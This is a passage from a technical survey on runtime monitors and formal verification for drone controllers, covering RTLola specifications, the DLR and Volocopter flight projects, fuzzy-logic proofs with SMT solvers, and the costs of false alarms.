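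A monitor that hands over control has to act before the drone crosses the boundary. RTLola can now predict the crossing by fitting a line or curve to recent values and extending it into the future. On ten simulated flights, a line through the last five values predicted 94.7 per cent of boundary violations a quarter of a second ahead, with false alarms in 0.7 per cent of the cases without a violation. For altitude limits the figures were 88 and 1.4 per cent, and accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. The braking drone in the earlier examples needs four seconds to stop, so its braking formula is a better basis for the handover. An engineer can write that formula directly into a stream specification.

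### Limits on memory and running time

In the pseudocode, each new value depends on the latest report and at most one earlier value, so the monitor can discard everything older. Before the flight, the RTLola software calculates how many old values of each stream the monitor must keep. It builds a graph with an arrow for each use of one stream by another and labels each arrow with the number of steps back in time. The largest label on any use of a stream is the number of its old values to keep. Here, the monitor keeps one old value of last_inside and none of any other stream, however long the flight lasts.

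The graph also gives an order of calculation, in this case inside, last_inside, outside_for and then the trigger. Each equation runs once per report and contains no loops, so engineers can count the operations and work out the longest they could take on a given processor. If two equations each need the other's current value, such as *a* = not *b* and *b* = *a*, no order exists and the software rejects the specification.

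Some useful rules have no fixed limit on the memory needed to monitor them. One example in *Two Ways to See the Future* requires a drone to reach a set height after each take-off and before the next one. The forward-looking version must keep its records until the outcome is clear, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. In the simulated flights, memory use stayed low because the monitor cleared its memory at each take-off or when the drone reached the height, but low memory use isn't guaranteed in other flights.

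Drone traffic creates a second difficulty because the number of other aircraft varies. The tutorial's final specification starts a new copy of its equations for each aircraft that appears, and Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that this requires unbounded memory if the number of aircraft has no limit. An engineer could limit memory by tracking only the nearest 50 aircraft, but would then have to show that no aircraft outside that group is dangerous. When streams are created during operation, an equation may also use a stream at a moment when it has no value. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) proposes checking this timing before the monitor runs.

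### Late and missing data

In the original Lola, all inputs arrive together. In traffic, a drone's own position and another aircraft's position usually arrive at different times, so an equation that computes the distance between them from simultaneous positions might never run. In RTLola, the engineer must therefore specify whether each equation runs when particular data arrive or at a fixed rate. RTLola rejects an equation that uses a stream directly at times when the stream may have no new value. The engineer can instead use the stream's most recent value, but must supply a default in case there is none yet.

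The default value for missing data affects safety. In the tutorial's example, the default distance is large, so a missing distance raises no alarm. It would often be better for a safety monitor to alert when data is missing.

Old data are also dangerous. At 20 metres per second, a position that is eight seconds old can be wrong by 160 metres. The tutorial's monitor stops tracking an aircraft after a ten-second check finds no new position, and treats it as out of range, although an aircraft whose transmitter has failed may be very close. Ten seconds without a new position would be far too long in the two-second encounter described earlier.

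The pseudocode has the same weakness, since it runs only when a report arrives. If the drone leaves its volume and its reports then stop, no alarm sounds. The remedy is an equation that runs on the monitor's own clock:

```
every 0.5 seconds:
trigger number of reports in the last second = 0   "Position lost"
```

### The German Aerospace Center's aircraft

*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes about a year of work applying Lola to ARTIS, a family of research drones at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The team interviewed the engineers responsible for each component and wrote the rules with them. The rules monitored conventional flight software, not a learned controller.

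One specification checks satellite positions by comparing the distance between two readings with the drone's measured speed multiplied by the elapsed time. If the distance between the readings is greater by more than a metre, the monitor reports an invalid signal. This would catch the sudden 50-metre jump discussed earlier, but not the slow drift. A receiver that keeps repeating the same position also passes, because the rule tests only for movement that is too large.

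A second specification finds periods of at least three seconds in which the drone's speed hardly changes, so engineers can compare these periods with the commands for hovering or steady flight. It also records the difference between commanded and actual velocity and warns of low fuel and battery levels. A third tracks the mission software's state changes and is supposed to raise an alarm if a landing takes more than 20 seconds.

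As printed, the landing alarm can never sound. The equation for the elapsed time gives zero whenever the drone is in the landing state, but the alarm requires both the landing state and an elapsed time above 20 seconds. The listing also spells the time limit's name in two ways, so it is probably not the exact text the team ran. Still, it shows that a specification can pass the automatic checks for a valid order of calculation and a fixed memory limit even if one of its alarms never works.

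The team first ran the monitors on recorded flights, processing logs of up to 15 minutes within seconds and using less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. The team then ran them on a flight computer connected to a simulated world. The navigation, control and mission software kept running at an average of 50 cycles a second. When the monitors processed 100 readings at once, the averages shifted slightly, to as much as 50.3. A single late cycle might not show up in an average. The monitors also shared a computer with the flight software, so they lacked the independence that a safety monitor needs.

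Developers adopted the language easily after the team added decimal arithmetic, trigonometry and a simpler way to describe state changes. Adolf and colleagues nevertheless call writing the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive". They judge it worthwhile because they used the same rules for debugging and testing, and as an exact record of what each component assumes about the others.

### The Volocopter project

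Volocopter, a German maker of electric multirotor aircraft, later took RTLola through more of the development process. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, describe three years of work by the company, DLR and the CISPA research centre. The monitors covered:

- **Flight phases.** The rules combine sensor readings to identify the current phase of flight and report when no phase fits.
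- **Remote control.** If the connection to the main control computer fails, the system must switch to the second one within 200 milliseconds. Other rules check details such as whether message numbers increase by one.
- **Aircraft health.** These rules check battery levels, voltage drops, accelerations and disagreements between sensors before take-off.
- **Airspace boundaries.** The monitor calculates the distance to each edge of the permitted area and estimates the time until the aircraft crosses it.
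- **Other aircraft.** The monitor compares the positions that aircraft broadcast with those from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.

The last of these matters most for drone traffic. It addresses the shared-sensor problem described earlier, but it checks the data about other aircraft and doesn't check whether the drone's manoeuvre keeps it away from them.

The team used the monitors in up to four settings: recorded flights, simulation, simulation with the real onboard hardware, and flight. The data format differed each time; early in the project, for example, the data came from a spreadsheet-like file, and in flight they came over a network connection. The main lesson was to leave the specification unchanged and put a separate conversion layer around it, which translates incoming data for the monitor and outgoing alarms for the receiving system. Changing the rules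 for each setting would have invalidated the earlier checks. When the monitor starts, the layer checks that the data contain a match for every input the rules require, but that match could still be wrong. If the layer passed a height in feet to a rule written for metres, the rule would give wrong answers however carefully engineers had checked it.

The test flight used the VoloDrone, a cargo aircraft that can carry 200 kilograms. The monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station and had no control over the aircraft, so the project does not test a handover to a backup. Baumeister and colleagues suggest automatic responses as a next step. The project is good evidence that engineers can use one specification from the first log file to a real flight, although not every monitor got as far as a flight test.

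RTLola can also turn a specification into a circuit on a separate programmable chip, which would make the monitor more independent than it was in the ARTIS tests, where it ran on a shared computer.

### Rules learned from failures

To write a rule by hand, someone must know what to look for. With a neural network that finds people in aerial photographs, engineers may not know which conditions make it fail. *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, 2025), a study by DLR and Italy's National Research Council, derives the rules from data instead.

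The monitor's rules were learned from 1,924 photographs, taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres, in which the position of every person was known. Each photograph had a record of several measured image properties and of whether the detector did well or badly on it. A learning program called a Logic Learning Machine then searched for if-then rules that connect the properties with the detector's performance. During flight, a monitor can measure the same properties of each new image and raise an alert if the image does not satisfy the rules for good performance, without any change to the detector.

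As an invented example of such a filter, suppose the detector does well on 1,000 images and badly on 300, and the program finds the rule "if brightness is above 0.3 and the image has enough sharp edges, the result is reliable". If 800 of the good images and 30 of the bad ones satisfy the rule, the share of bad images falls from 23 per cent overall to under 4 per cent among those accepted. However, the monitor also rejects 200 images on which the detector would have done well.

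Filtering out the images that the learned rules linked to bad performance improved the detector's precision (the share of its reports that are real people) and recall (the share of real people that it finds). Narteni and colleagues present this as a starting point for further tests.

A separate DLR project gives an idea of how large such gains can be, though engineers set its limits by hand. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone carrying a detector over mannequins and used RTLola to check the drone's height, speed and camera angle. The limits were a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical. The detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51 over all the labelled test images, compared with 0.96 and 0.87 for images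 taken within the limits.

Part of this gain comes from the design of the test. The team deliberately flew too high, too low and too fast, tilted the camera by 45 degrees and once covered the lens with tape, all of which lowered the overall figures. Recall within the limits also leaves out the people in rejected images. Suppose the test includes 100 people, half of them in images the monitor accepts. The detector alone finds 51. With the monitor, it finds about 43 of the 50 in accepted images, and the system ignores its results for the other 50. Recall rises to 87 per cent, but the system finds fewer people. The monitor makes a landing safer only if the drone responds safely to a rejected image, for example by hovering or handing over to a pilot.

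Both studies monitor whether a network can detect people on the ground, and neither tests whether a drone keeps its distance from other aircraft. Another DLR work, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), also reports that specified monitors safeguarded machine learning components and drone operations in flight tests.

The method could in principle be applied to separation. Engineers could run NASA's learned controller through thousands of simulated encounters, record which ones ended in a loss of separation, and search for rules about crossing angle, closing speed and nearby traffic. The results would depend heavily on the encounters they chose. NASA's training scenarios alone, for example, would provide no evidence about head-on meetings, and very rare failures would probably leave no examples to learn from.

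### Choosing a format

| | Fuzzy rules | Stream specification | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Graded score with a sharp alarm line | Usually sharp, but can calculate a score | Usually sharp |
| **Memory of the past** | Only if an input supplies it | Built into the language | Only if a measured property supplies it |
| **Effort to write** | A few rules, then tuning of the curves | Exact definitions, often from several engineers | Little writing, but many labelled examples |
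| **What an engineer must trust** | The curves, conclusions and alarm line | The equations, the data conversion and the software that runs them | The examples, the labels, the chosen properties and the learning program |

A stream specification is the most natural choice for a handover to a backup controller, because the condition for recovery is already an equation and the problem involves delays. Fuzzy rules are more useful for ranking several moderate risks, such as a drone that is slightly off course and fairly near another. Learned rules work best for questions that engineers cannot answer from physics, such as when a camera image is too poor for a particular network.

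These formats can be combined. The four-rule fuzzy score in the previous section is ordinary arithmetic, so an engineer could write it as an output stream and raise the alarm only after the score has stayed above 0.6 for half a second. That would prevent most of the flickering near the alarm line, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel another 10 metres before the alarm. The engineer could also add limits learned from data to the specification as fixed numbers, but would then have to trust the examples they were learned from.

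## What can be proved about a rule-based layer

Readable rules can still be wrong. The landing alarm that could never sound and the take-off rules whose output dipped both looked reasonable. A proof can rule out a particular mistake for every possible input, as it can for neural networks. Fuzzy rules suit such proofs because, with the right curves, they reduce to short formulas.

In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) verified a fuzzy controller that steers drones by itself, not a monitor of a learned controller. Its closest counterpart in a runtime assurance system would be the backup controller. The study combines proofs with a large traffic simulation, in which drones using the verified controller still collided twice.

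### From triangles to polynomials

A triangular membership function rises linearly to its peak and then falls linearly. If each triangle ends exactly where its neighbour peaks, any measured value belongs to at most two triangles, and its degrees of membership add up to 1. Between two neighbouring peaks, both degrees are linear functions of the measurement.

The rules multiply these degrees, and a product of straight-line functions is a polynomial. With two inputs *x* and *y* and a constant conclusion for each rule, the output between neighbouring peaks is

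*a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers. They change when an input passes a peak, so the whole rule base becomes a patchwork of polynomials. Engineers call each patch a mode. Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, used seven triangles for each of two inputs. That leaves six gaps between peaks for each input, and so 6 × 6 = 36 modes.

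The four-rule risk score from the earlier section already has this form. Its formula was

risk = 0.05 + 0.65*n* + 0.35*o* − 0.05*no*,

where *n* is the degree of "near" and *o* the degree of "off course". Each of these curves has two flat ends and one slope, so the score has nine modes. Bell-shaped curves would bring exponentials into the formula, and solvers handle those far less well.

### How a solver searches for a violation

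An SMT solver takes a formula and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. To prove a safety property, engineers give the solver the property's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the property holds for every input.

Suppose an engineer wants the four-rule monitor to raise its alarm whenever another drone is within 100 metres. The alarm sounds at a score of 0.6, so the engineer asks the solver for a distance *d* and a deviation from the route *e* such that

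0 ≤ *d* ≤ 100, *e* ≥ 0 and risk < 0.6.

One part of the solver picks a mode, and another checks whether the arithmetic has a solution in that mode. If there is none, the solver rules out the mode, often together with others that fail for the same reason. Here it soon finds a solution at *d* = 100 and *e* = 0, where the score is only 0.48, so a drone on its route gets no alarm.

The engineer can now change the rules or settle for a weaker property. If the limit is 73 metres instead of 100, *n* is at least 0.846 and the score is at least 0.6. Straying from the route can only raise the score. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

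Siaulys (2017), in *Verification of advanced controllers for safety-critical systems*, notes that such methods can in principle check any control requirement expressible in first-order logic, the standard logic for statements using "for all" and "there exists". In practice, the solver may run out of time or memory and give no answer.

A model checker extends the search to systems that change from step to step. It can use induction, proving that a property holds at the start and that, if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. Cook and colleagues used the model checker JKind to check their drones' choice of manoeuvre and the SMT solver Z3 to check the direction of the turns.

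### The controller they verified

The system has two layers. When two drones are within 0.4 nautical miles (741 metres) of each other, a central service predicts their paths. If they are due to pass within 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) of each other in the next two minutes, the service tells one of them to turn. If they still come within 185 metres, each drone avoids the other without communicating. Each drone's sensors cover only the half circle ahead of it. A collision means coming within 60 metres horizontally and 50 feet vertically. The two-second encounter described earlier used the same horizontal distances and closing speed.

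In the collision avoidance layer, each drone calculates when it and the other drone would reach the point where their paths cross. The one that would arrive first chooses "go in front", and the other chooses "go behind". If they would arrive together, both turn right. This last rule prevents the problem in the earlier example, where two drones running copies of the NASA network got stuck mirroring each other's turns. Separate rules cover parallel courses and hovering drones.

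For "go in front" and "go behind", fuzzy rules then determine how sharply to turn. The other manoeuvres use a fixed turn at half the maximum rate.

### One proof by hand

Let *p* be the other drone's heading relative to this one, divided by 360 degrees. Head-on is 0.5, and below 0.5 the other drone is moving from right to left. Let *k* be the product of closeness and closing speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

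*k* = (1 − distance/185) × (closing speed/61.8).

For *p* below 0.5, two rules apply to a drone that has chosen "go in front". One concludes "turn left", with weight (1 − 2*p*)*k*, and the other concludes "straight on", with weight 2*pk*. The output runs from −1, the hardest right turn, to 1, the hardest left turn.

The system cuts off the triangle for "turn left" at the first weight and the triangle for "straight on" at the second. It adds the two shapes and takes the midpoint of the highest part. That part is a plateau from (1 − 2*p*)*k* to 1 − 2*pk*, so

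turn command = [(1 − 2*p*)*k* + 1 − 2*pk*]/2 = (1 + *k*(1 − 4*p*))/2.

A drone has to turn left to pass in front of another coming from its right, which requires a positive command. Because *p* is below 0.5, 1 − 4*p* is greater than −1, and because *k* lies between 0 and 1, *k*(1 − 4*p*) is too. The bracket is therefore always positive, and so is the command.

Z3 proved the same for the three remaining combinations, in which the other drone comes from the left, this drone goes behind it, or both. Their formulas are mirror images of this one.

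The proof is about the polynomial, so it applies to the fuzzy rules only as far as the polynomial matches them. The two differ only when *k* is exactly 0, where neither rule applies. Ordinary fuzzy software would then return some default, probably zero, whereas the formula gives 0.5. This difference could matter in another system, but it is harmless here because *k* is zero only at the edge of the sensor range or when the drones aren't getting closer.

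### The right direction, but too gently

The proof does not cover how sharply the drone turns. When *p* is above 0.25, meaning the other drone is approaching, 1 − 4*p* is negative, so the turn command gets weaker as *k* grows. As a result, the drone turns less sharply the closer and faster the other one comes.

Take two fixed-wing drones whose headings differ by 162 degrees, so that *p* is 0.45, and hold their closing speed at 61 metres per second:

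| Distance | *k* | Turn command | After scaling by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 m | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 120 m | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

*Turn commands as a share of the maximum turn rate.*

This is because, under the rules, an almost head-on drone counts mostly as "centre", and the rule for "centre" outputs "straight on". That rule gets more weight as the encounter becomes more urgent.

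Cook and colleagues noticed that the turns were too weak to prevent collisions, especially head-on ones, so they multiplied the output by 1.58. The proof of direction still held because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. It would also have held with a factor of 0.01, which would have made the turns even weaker. A solver could have caught the weakness by checking whether the command ever falls as *k* rises.

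After the scaling, the team simulated 14,400 encounters between two drones and found no collisions. The closest pass, between two fixed-wing drones meeting head-on, was 60.8 metres, 0.8 metres outside the limit. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the fixed-wing drones could turn at up to 61 degrees per second. At their speed of 60 knots, turning that fast requires a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity. The drone in the earlier two-second calculation, which turned more gently, passed about 10 metres from its neighbour.

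### A boundary that left out its own end

The team also wrote requirements for the choice of manoeuvre. For instance, if one drone goes in front, the other must go behind, and two drones meeting head-on must both turn left or both turn right. The final version met all these requirements for every pair of drones that can sense each other.

In an earlier version of the rules, JKind found a failure when two drones flew on exactly opposite headings with a minute sideways offset. One turned left and the other turned right, which took both to the same side because they were facing each other. The cause was a range of angles that excluded one of its end points, as happens when a programmer types "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A different rule therefore applied to a drone exactly at that end point.

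This is probably the study's best argument for formal methods. Random simulation would almost never draw that exact angle, and a person reading the rules could easily miss it. JKind returned the numbers, and the team corrected the boundary.

The final version is proved to make one drone go in front and the other behind, but the proof assumes that both drones have the same, exact information. Suppose two drones meet almost head-on and would reach the crossing point in 2.00 and 2.02 seconds. With an error of a few hundredths of a second, each may calculate that it will arrive first. Both then choose "go in front", one turns left and the other turns right, and they again move to the same side. Cook and colleagues list sensor uncertainty as future work.

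### Two collisions between verified drones

The full simulation covered about 2,500 square miles of central Ohio, with up to 184 drones in the air on deliveries, crop surveys and other missions. The team ran it first with only the onboard collision avoidance, then with the central separation service added.

| | Collision avoidance only | With separation service |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 25,116 | 9,277 |
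| Approaches within 741 m | 26,576 | 33,550 |
| Losses of separation (185 m) | 8,263 | 3,579 |
| Losses of separation per flight hour | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Collisions (60 m) | 2 | 0 |

Two collisions in 25,116 hours is a rate of about 8 per 100,000 flight hours. This is about 800 times the earlier example target of one in ten million hours, although the collision count can include drones that passed 60 metres apart without touching.

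The absence of collisions in the second run is weak evidence for the conclusion Cook and colleagues draw from it, that the separation service improved overall safety. At the first run's rate, the second run's 9,277 hours would produce 0.74 collisions on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.74), or 48 per cent. By the 3/*n* bound, the second run is compatible with a rate as high as 32 per 100,000 hours, four times the rate observed in the first.

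The effect on losses of separation is also hard to interpret. With the service on, 11 per cent of approaches became losses of separation, compared with 31 per cent without it. But there were more than three times as many approaches per flight hour with the service on, so losses per hour rose slightly. The avoidance turns may have repeatedly brought the same drones back towards each other, or the traffic in the two runs may have differed. The team attributes the lower flight hours to drones finishing their missions sooner, which would be surprising for drones that make more detours.

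The cause of the two collisions is clearer. In both, two drones were flying side by side on almost parallel courses. Each detected the other and turned away, as the proof requires. The turn moved the other drone out of the half circle that the sensors cover. The controller had no memory, so it treated the danger as over and returned control to the navigation software, which turned the drone back towards its route and brought the other drone into view again.

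The navigation software also turned the drones harder than the avoidance rules did. If each avoidance turn takes a drone 10 degrees away and each navigation turn brings it 12 degrees back, it turns a net 2 degrees back in every cycle. The drones zigzagged closer together until they were within 60 metres.

The drones collided even though every avoidance turn was in the right direction. The proof covered only the controller at a single moment, but the collisions came from the loop formed by the controller, the navigation software, the sensors and the motion of both aircraft. The switching between avoidance and navigation is the chattering described earlier. A latch that kept avoidance in control until the other drone was well clear would probably have prevented it.

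### Pushing the right way is not enough

The same gap appears in a much simpler system. Arnett and colleagues, including two of the three members of the drone team, tested a fuzzy controller that balances an upside-down pendulum. They used Z3 to prove that the controller pushes the pendulum back whenever it is leaning one way and falling further that way. They then tried to prove that the pendulum stays near upright.

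One way to prove that a controller is stable is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases while the controller is running. A test of one candidate was inconclusive, but this doesn't mean that the controller is unstable, since a different candidate might have worked. In simulation, the controller settled a pendulum faster than a standard linear controller did.

Proving that a controller always corrects an error in the right direction doesn't prove that the error will shrink. Suppose that each correction is three times the size of the error. An error of 1 then becomes −2, then 4, then −8, doubling in size each time.

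### A third drone

The proofs cover only pairs of drones. When three or more are in conflict, each drone calculates its turn command separately for each of the others and then averages the results.

Suppose a drone is flying north while one drone crosses from its right and another from its left, both at right angles. The northbound drone would reach both crossing points first, so it chooses "go in front" for each. For a right-angle crossing *p* is 0.25, so the term 1 − 4*p* is zero, and at any distance the command is exactly +0.5 for the drone from the right and −0.5 for the drone from the left. The two commands average to zero, so the northbound drone flies straight on.

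The proof shows that each of the two commands is correct, but their average carries out neither. If all three drones fly at 60 knots without turning, and the northbound one reaches a shared crossing point a second before the others, it passes about 22 metres from each of them. The other two would normally turn to pass behind it, but the pairwise proofs don't rule out a collision.

A proof for three drones would have to treat all of them together, because each drone's turn affects what the others do next. Each additional drone also adds at least four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). The same difficulty limits proofs about neural networks to two aircraft, and it remains even when the rules are easy to read.

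### Bringing the motion into the proof

Some properties of the whole loop can be proved for a single hovering neighbour, even with a learned controller inside the loop. One example is the improved fuzzy monitor from the earlier section, which measures "near" by the room left after braking. "Near" is 1 when no room is left and falls to 0 when 100 metres are left. The monitor checks ten times a second and hands control to a braking backup when the score reaches 0.6. The drone has a top speed of 20 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at 5 metres per second squared.

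The proof has three steps.

1. The score is never less than 0.05 + 0.65*n*. If it is below 0.6, *n* is below 0.847, so the drone has more than 15 metres of room.
2. Between two checks, even full acceleration towards the neighbour uses up less than 4 metres of room.
3. If the flight starts without an alarm, the drone therefore still has more than 11 metres of room at the first check that raises one. The backup then stops it at least 71 metres from its neighbour.

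The argument is an induction of the kind a model checker performs. Like the general argument for runtime assurance, it holds no matter how the network chooses its commands.

The proof holds only if the neighbour stays still, the measurements are exact and the backup brakes at full strength immediately. A half-second delay before braking, as in the two-second encounter, could use up another 19 metres, which is more than the margin. The designer would then have to lower the alarm line and accept earlier interventions.

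Cook and colleagues also propose modelling the surroundings more realistically in the verification tools, so that the tools can check whether drones ever lose separation and not just which way they turn in a single decision.

### Trees that train themselves

In the systems described so far, people wrote most of the rules. In a genetic fuzzy tree, an evolutionary search adjusts the curves and conclusions of many small fuzzy systems. The search starts with a population of candidate trees, scores each one in a simulator, combines the best, makes small random changes, and repeats. A tree trained this way is itself a learned controller, though its parts are readable. Verifying it is therefore an alternative to placing a separate monitor beside a neural network.

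Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, applied this approach to a drone that has to stay inside a virtual corridor while it collects targets. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature article that the team approved, describes the set-up. Five distance sensors, called whiskers, point forward and to the sides and measure how far away the corridor walls are. The team wrote four requirements:

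- At its minimum or maximum speed, the drone must never receive a command beyond its capabilities.
- If the front whisker is shorter than the space the drone needs for turning, it should not turn.
- If a side whisker measures less than 50 metres to the wall, the drone should turn away from that wall.
- If the drone is flying straight along the middle of a straight corridor, it should stay level.

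The second requirement is odd as the article words it, because a drone that faces a wall and may not turn needs another way to avoid it. The third resembles the proof about turn direction in the 2017 study. It requires the drone to turn away from the wall but doesn't guarantee that the drone will turn sharply enough to miss it.

The trained tree flew the corridor successfully in many scenarios, but the formal check showed that it still violated several of the four requirements. Research Outreach doesn't specify which ones. The article also says the verification gives the team confidence that the system will behave as intended, which is hard to reconcile with these violations. The fairer reading is that the tree performed well in simulation and the team learned of the violations before anyone flew it.

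### Finding violations and repairing them

A later study, *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023), followed the process through to the repairs. It used the same kind of controller and tools, though it is not a drone study. The researchers trained a genetic fuzzy tree to command a small force in the video game StarCraft 2. After 9,000 simulated battles, the tree could win a fight that the game's own controller lost, but it then failed three of its four safety requirements.

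The first failure involved the requirement that a medical aircraft must give very low priority to a soldier who is healthy and not under attack. JKind found a counterexample in which a soldier with full health and no damage had a priority of 0.3, above the limit of 0.25. The rule for this situation assigned "low" priority instead of "very low", so adding one word fixed it.

Another requirement limited when a tank could fire near friendly soldiers who were already hurt. The tank fires when its score for a shot exceeds 0.5, and JKind found a forbidden shot that scored 0.55. Three connected fuzzy systems produce that score, so the team could choose what to change. They lowered the output of the system that rates how safe a shot is, because that kept the meaning of the rules intact, and the repaired tree passed the check.

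The strictest requirement was that the tank must never hit a friendly soldier. The team adjusted the rules by hand until JKind proved this too. The proof was valid, but winning was not among the requirements. In the test battle, the tank held its fire while the enemy surrounded a soldier, and its side lost.

Training happened to satisfy the remaining requirement, that soldiers not waste shots on a target another soldier had already chosen. JKind proved that this requirement held for every input, which running the 9,000 battles could not have shown.

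These repairs are an advantage over neural networks, because an engineer could find the rule responsible for a counterexample and correct it. With a network, a counterexample shows that something is wrong but not which of thousands of weights to change. The proofs cover only the controller, however. Ernest and colleagues did not model the game's movement and damage, so they could not prove that a soldier would survive. All three work for Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used.

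### How the effort grows

Splitting the take-off rules into three stages kept the rule base short. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs, because a single system with *m* words for each of *n* inputs needs *mⁿ* rules:

| System | Inputs | Rules in the tree | Rules in a single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank firing (Ernest and colleagues) | 4 | 75 | 625 |
| Whole game controller (Ernest and colleagues) | 10 | 150 | 39,062,500 |

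The largest single system did not fit in the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. The team reduced it to about 4.2 million rules, but it learned far less well than the tree with the same amount of training.

Fewer rules don't always make a proof easier. Suppose each fuzzy system uses five overlapping triangles per input, which leaves four gaps between peaks. A single system with the tank's four inputs has 4⁴ = 256 modes. The tree's three systems have two inputs and 16 modes each, which gives up to 16³ = 4,096 combinations. Many of these can't occur for any input, and a good solver discards them in bulk. But feeding one system's output into the next also makes the polynomials more complicated.

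The tree helps most when a requirement concerns only one of its parts. To check the priority of a healthy soldier, JKind needed only the small system that sets it, which has two inputs and 25 rules. A requirement that involves every measurement gets no such benefit. Ernest and colleagues expect the single four-input system to be harder to verify than the tree, but they give no solver times to confirm this.

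For polynomials, the number of variables usually affects proof time more than the number of rules does. The general method that is guaranteed to find an answer can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Problems with two or three inputs are easy, but a requirement about ten aircraft over thirty seconds would involve hundreds of variables, even if the rule base fitted on one page.

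### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced more verifiable fuzzy trees than proofs about them. *A Genetic Fuzzy-Enabled Framework on Robotic Manipulation for In-Space Servicing* (2025) describes a tree that adjusts a standard controller for a robot in space. The combination beat the standard controller in every case examined, but the paper leaves further verification to future work.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) addresses the translation problem with software that converts short Python control programs directly into formulas for Z3, so nobody has to derive a polynomial by hand. Each "if" in the program becomes a choice in the formula. The proofs hold for all valid inputs, but only if the program uses operations the translator supports and finishes normally. The paper leaves crashes and some other errors to testing. A monitor that crashes raises no alarm, so a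 safety case would also need evidence about crashes.

Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, designed a tree for verification from the start. It estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails, and neither controls a drone nor monitors a drone controller. It covers 13 sensors with 411 rules, while a single system with three words per sensor would need 1,594,323. Its curves are made of straight-line pieces, its rules have constant conclusions, and it has no memory, so the whole tree is a piecewise polynomial function.

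Henry and colleagues, from the same Cincinnati group as the team behind the take-off system, also guarded against the kind of dip that spoiled that system's output. The triangles overlap without gaps. In the upper levels of the tree, the software builds the conclusions by adding steps that are never negative, so more damage can never lead to a longer predicted life. The paper lists this as a property that a solver could prove, along with limits on the outputs, coverage of all inputs, and the rule that maximum damage means no remaining life. Henry and colleagues did not run a solver, and they say that they have not finished proving any of these properties.

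The last of those proofs would guarantee little, because the rule applies to the damage that the tree estimates, not the actual damage in the engine. The sensor averages recorded in cruising flight don't clearly reveal a worn fan. In tests on engines with only a fan fault, the estimated damage rose only part of the way, the predicted life stayed close to its maximum, and the typical error was 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults. A proof about a drone monitor has the same limit when the position data are wrong, as in the earlier example of the faulty satellite receiver.

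## What monitoring costs in performance

The proofs in the previous section do not count needless interventions, so a monitor could be proved to always intervene in time even if it never let the drone take off. Needless interventions reduce the number of deliveries, and in traffic a needless manoeuvre can create a new hazard.

### What to measure

A **missed hazard** is a dangerous situation in which the monitor does not intervene. A **false alarm** is an unnecessary intervention. Engineers can also measure the share of time the learned controller stays in control, the share of missions completed, the delay, and the number of **secondary conflicts**, which are new conflicts that an avoidance manoeuvre creates with other aircraft.

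Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the mission performance lost. They developed these measures for networks that interpret sensor data, but the definitions also fit a monitor of a separation controller.

Suppose that of 1,000 flights without a monitor, 20 end in a collision and 980 deliver. With the monitor, 5 collide, 930 deliver and 65 turn back. If each collision counts as one unit of hazard and each delivery as one unit of performance, the safety gain is 0.015 per flight, the residual hazard is 0.005 and the availability loss is 0.05.

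Researchers can identify unnecessary interventions by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. If the monitor caused no collisions itself, 15 of the 65 interventions prevented a collision, and the other 50 stopped drones that would have completed their deliveries.

Even a monitor that works as designed makes needless interventions. The braking monitor described earlier takes over at about 102 metres, even if the network would have turned away safely a moment later. Only a replay without the monitor can show whether the braking was needed.

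The count of false alarms also depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data from monitors that detect signs of a network error. The two differ because a network may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. If a drone using NASA's separation network met another drone head-on and the network chose a good heading, an alarm would be correct as a detection of unfamiliar traffic but false as a prediction of error.

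False alarms can be dangerous. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) points out that a monitor that rejects too many safe landing zones prolongs the search, which is hazardous for a drone that has to land.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose the drone is in real danger at one check in 10,000. The monitor raises an alarm at 99 per cent of the dangerous checks and at 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million checks, this gives:

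| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

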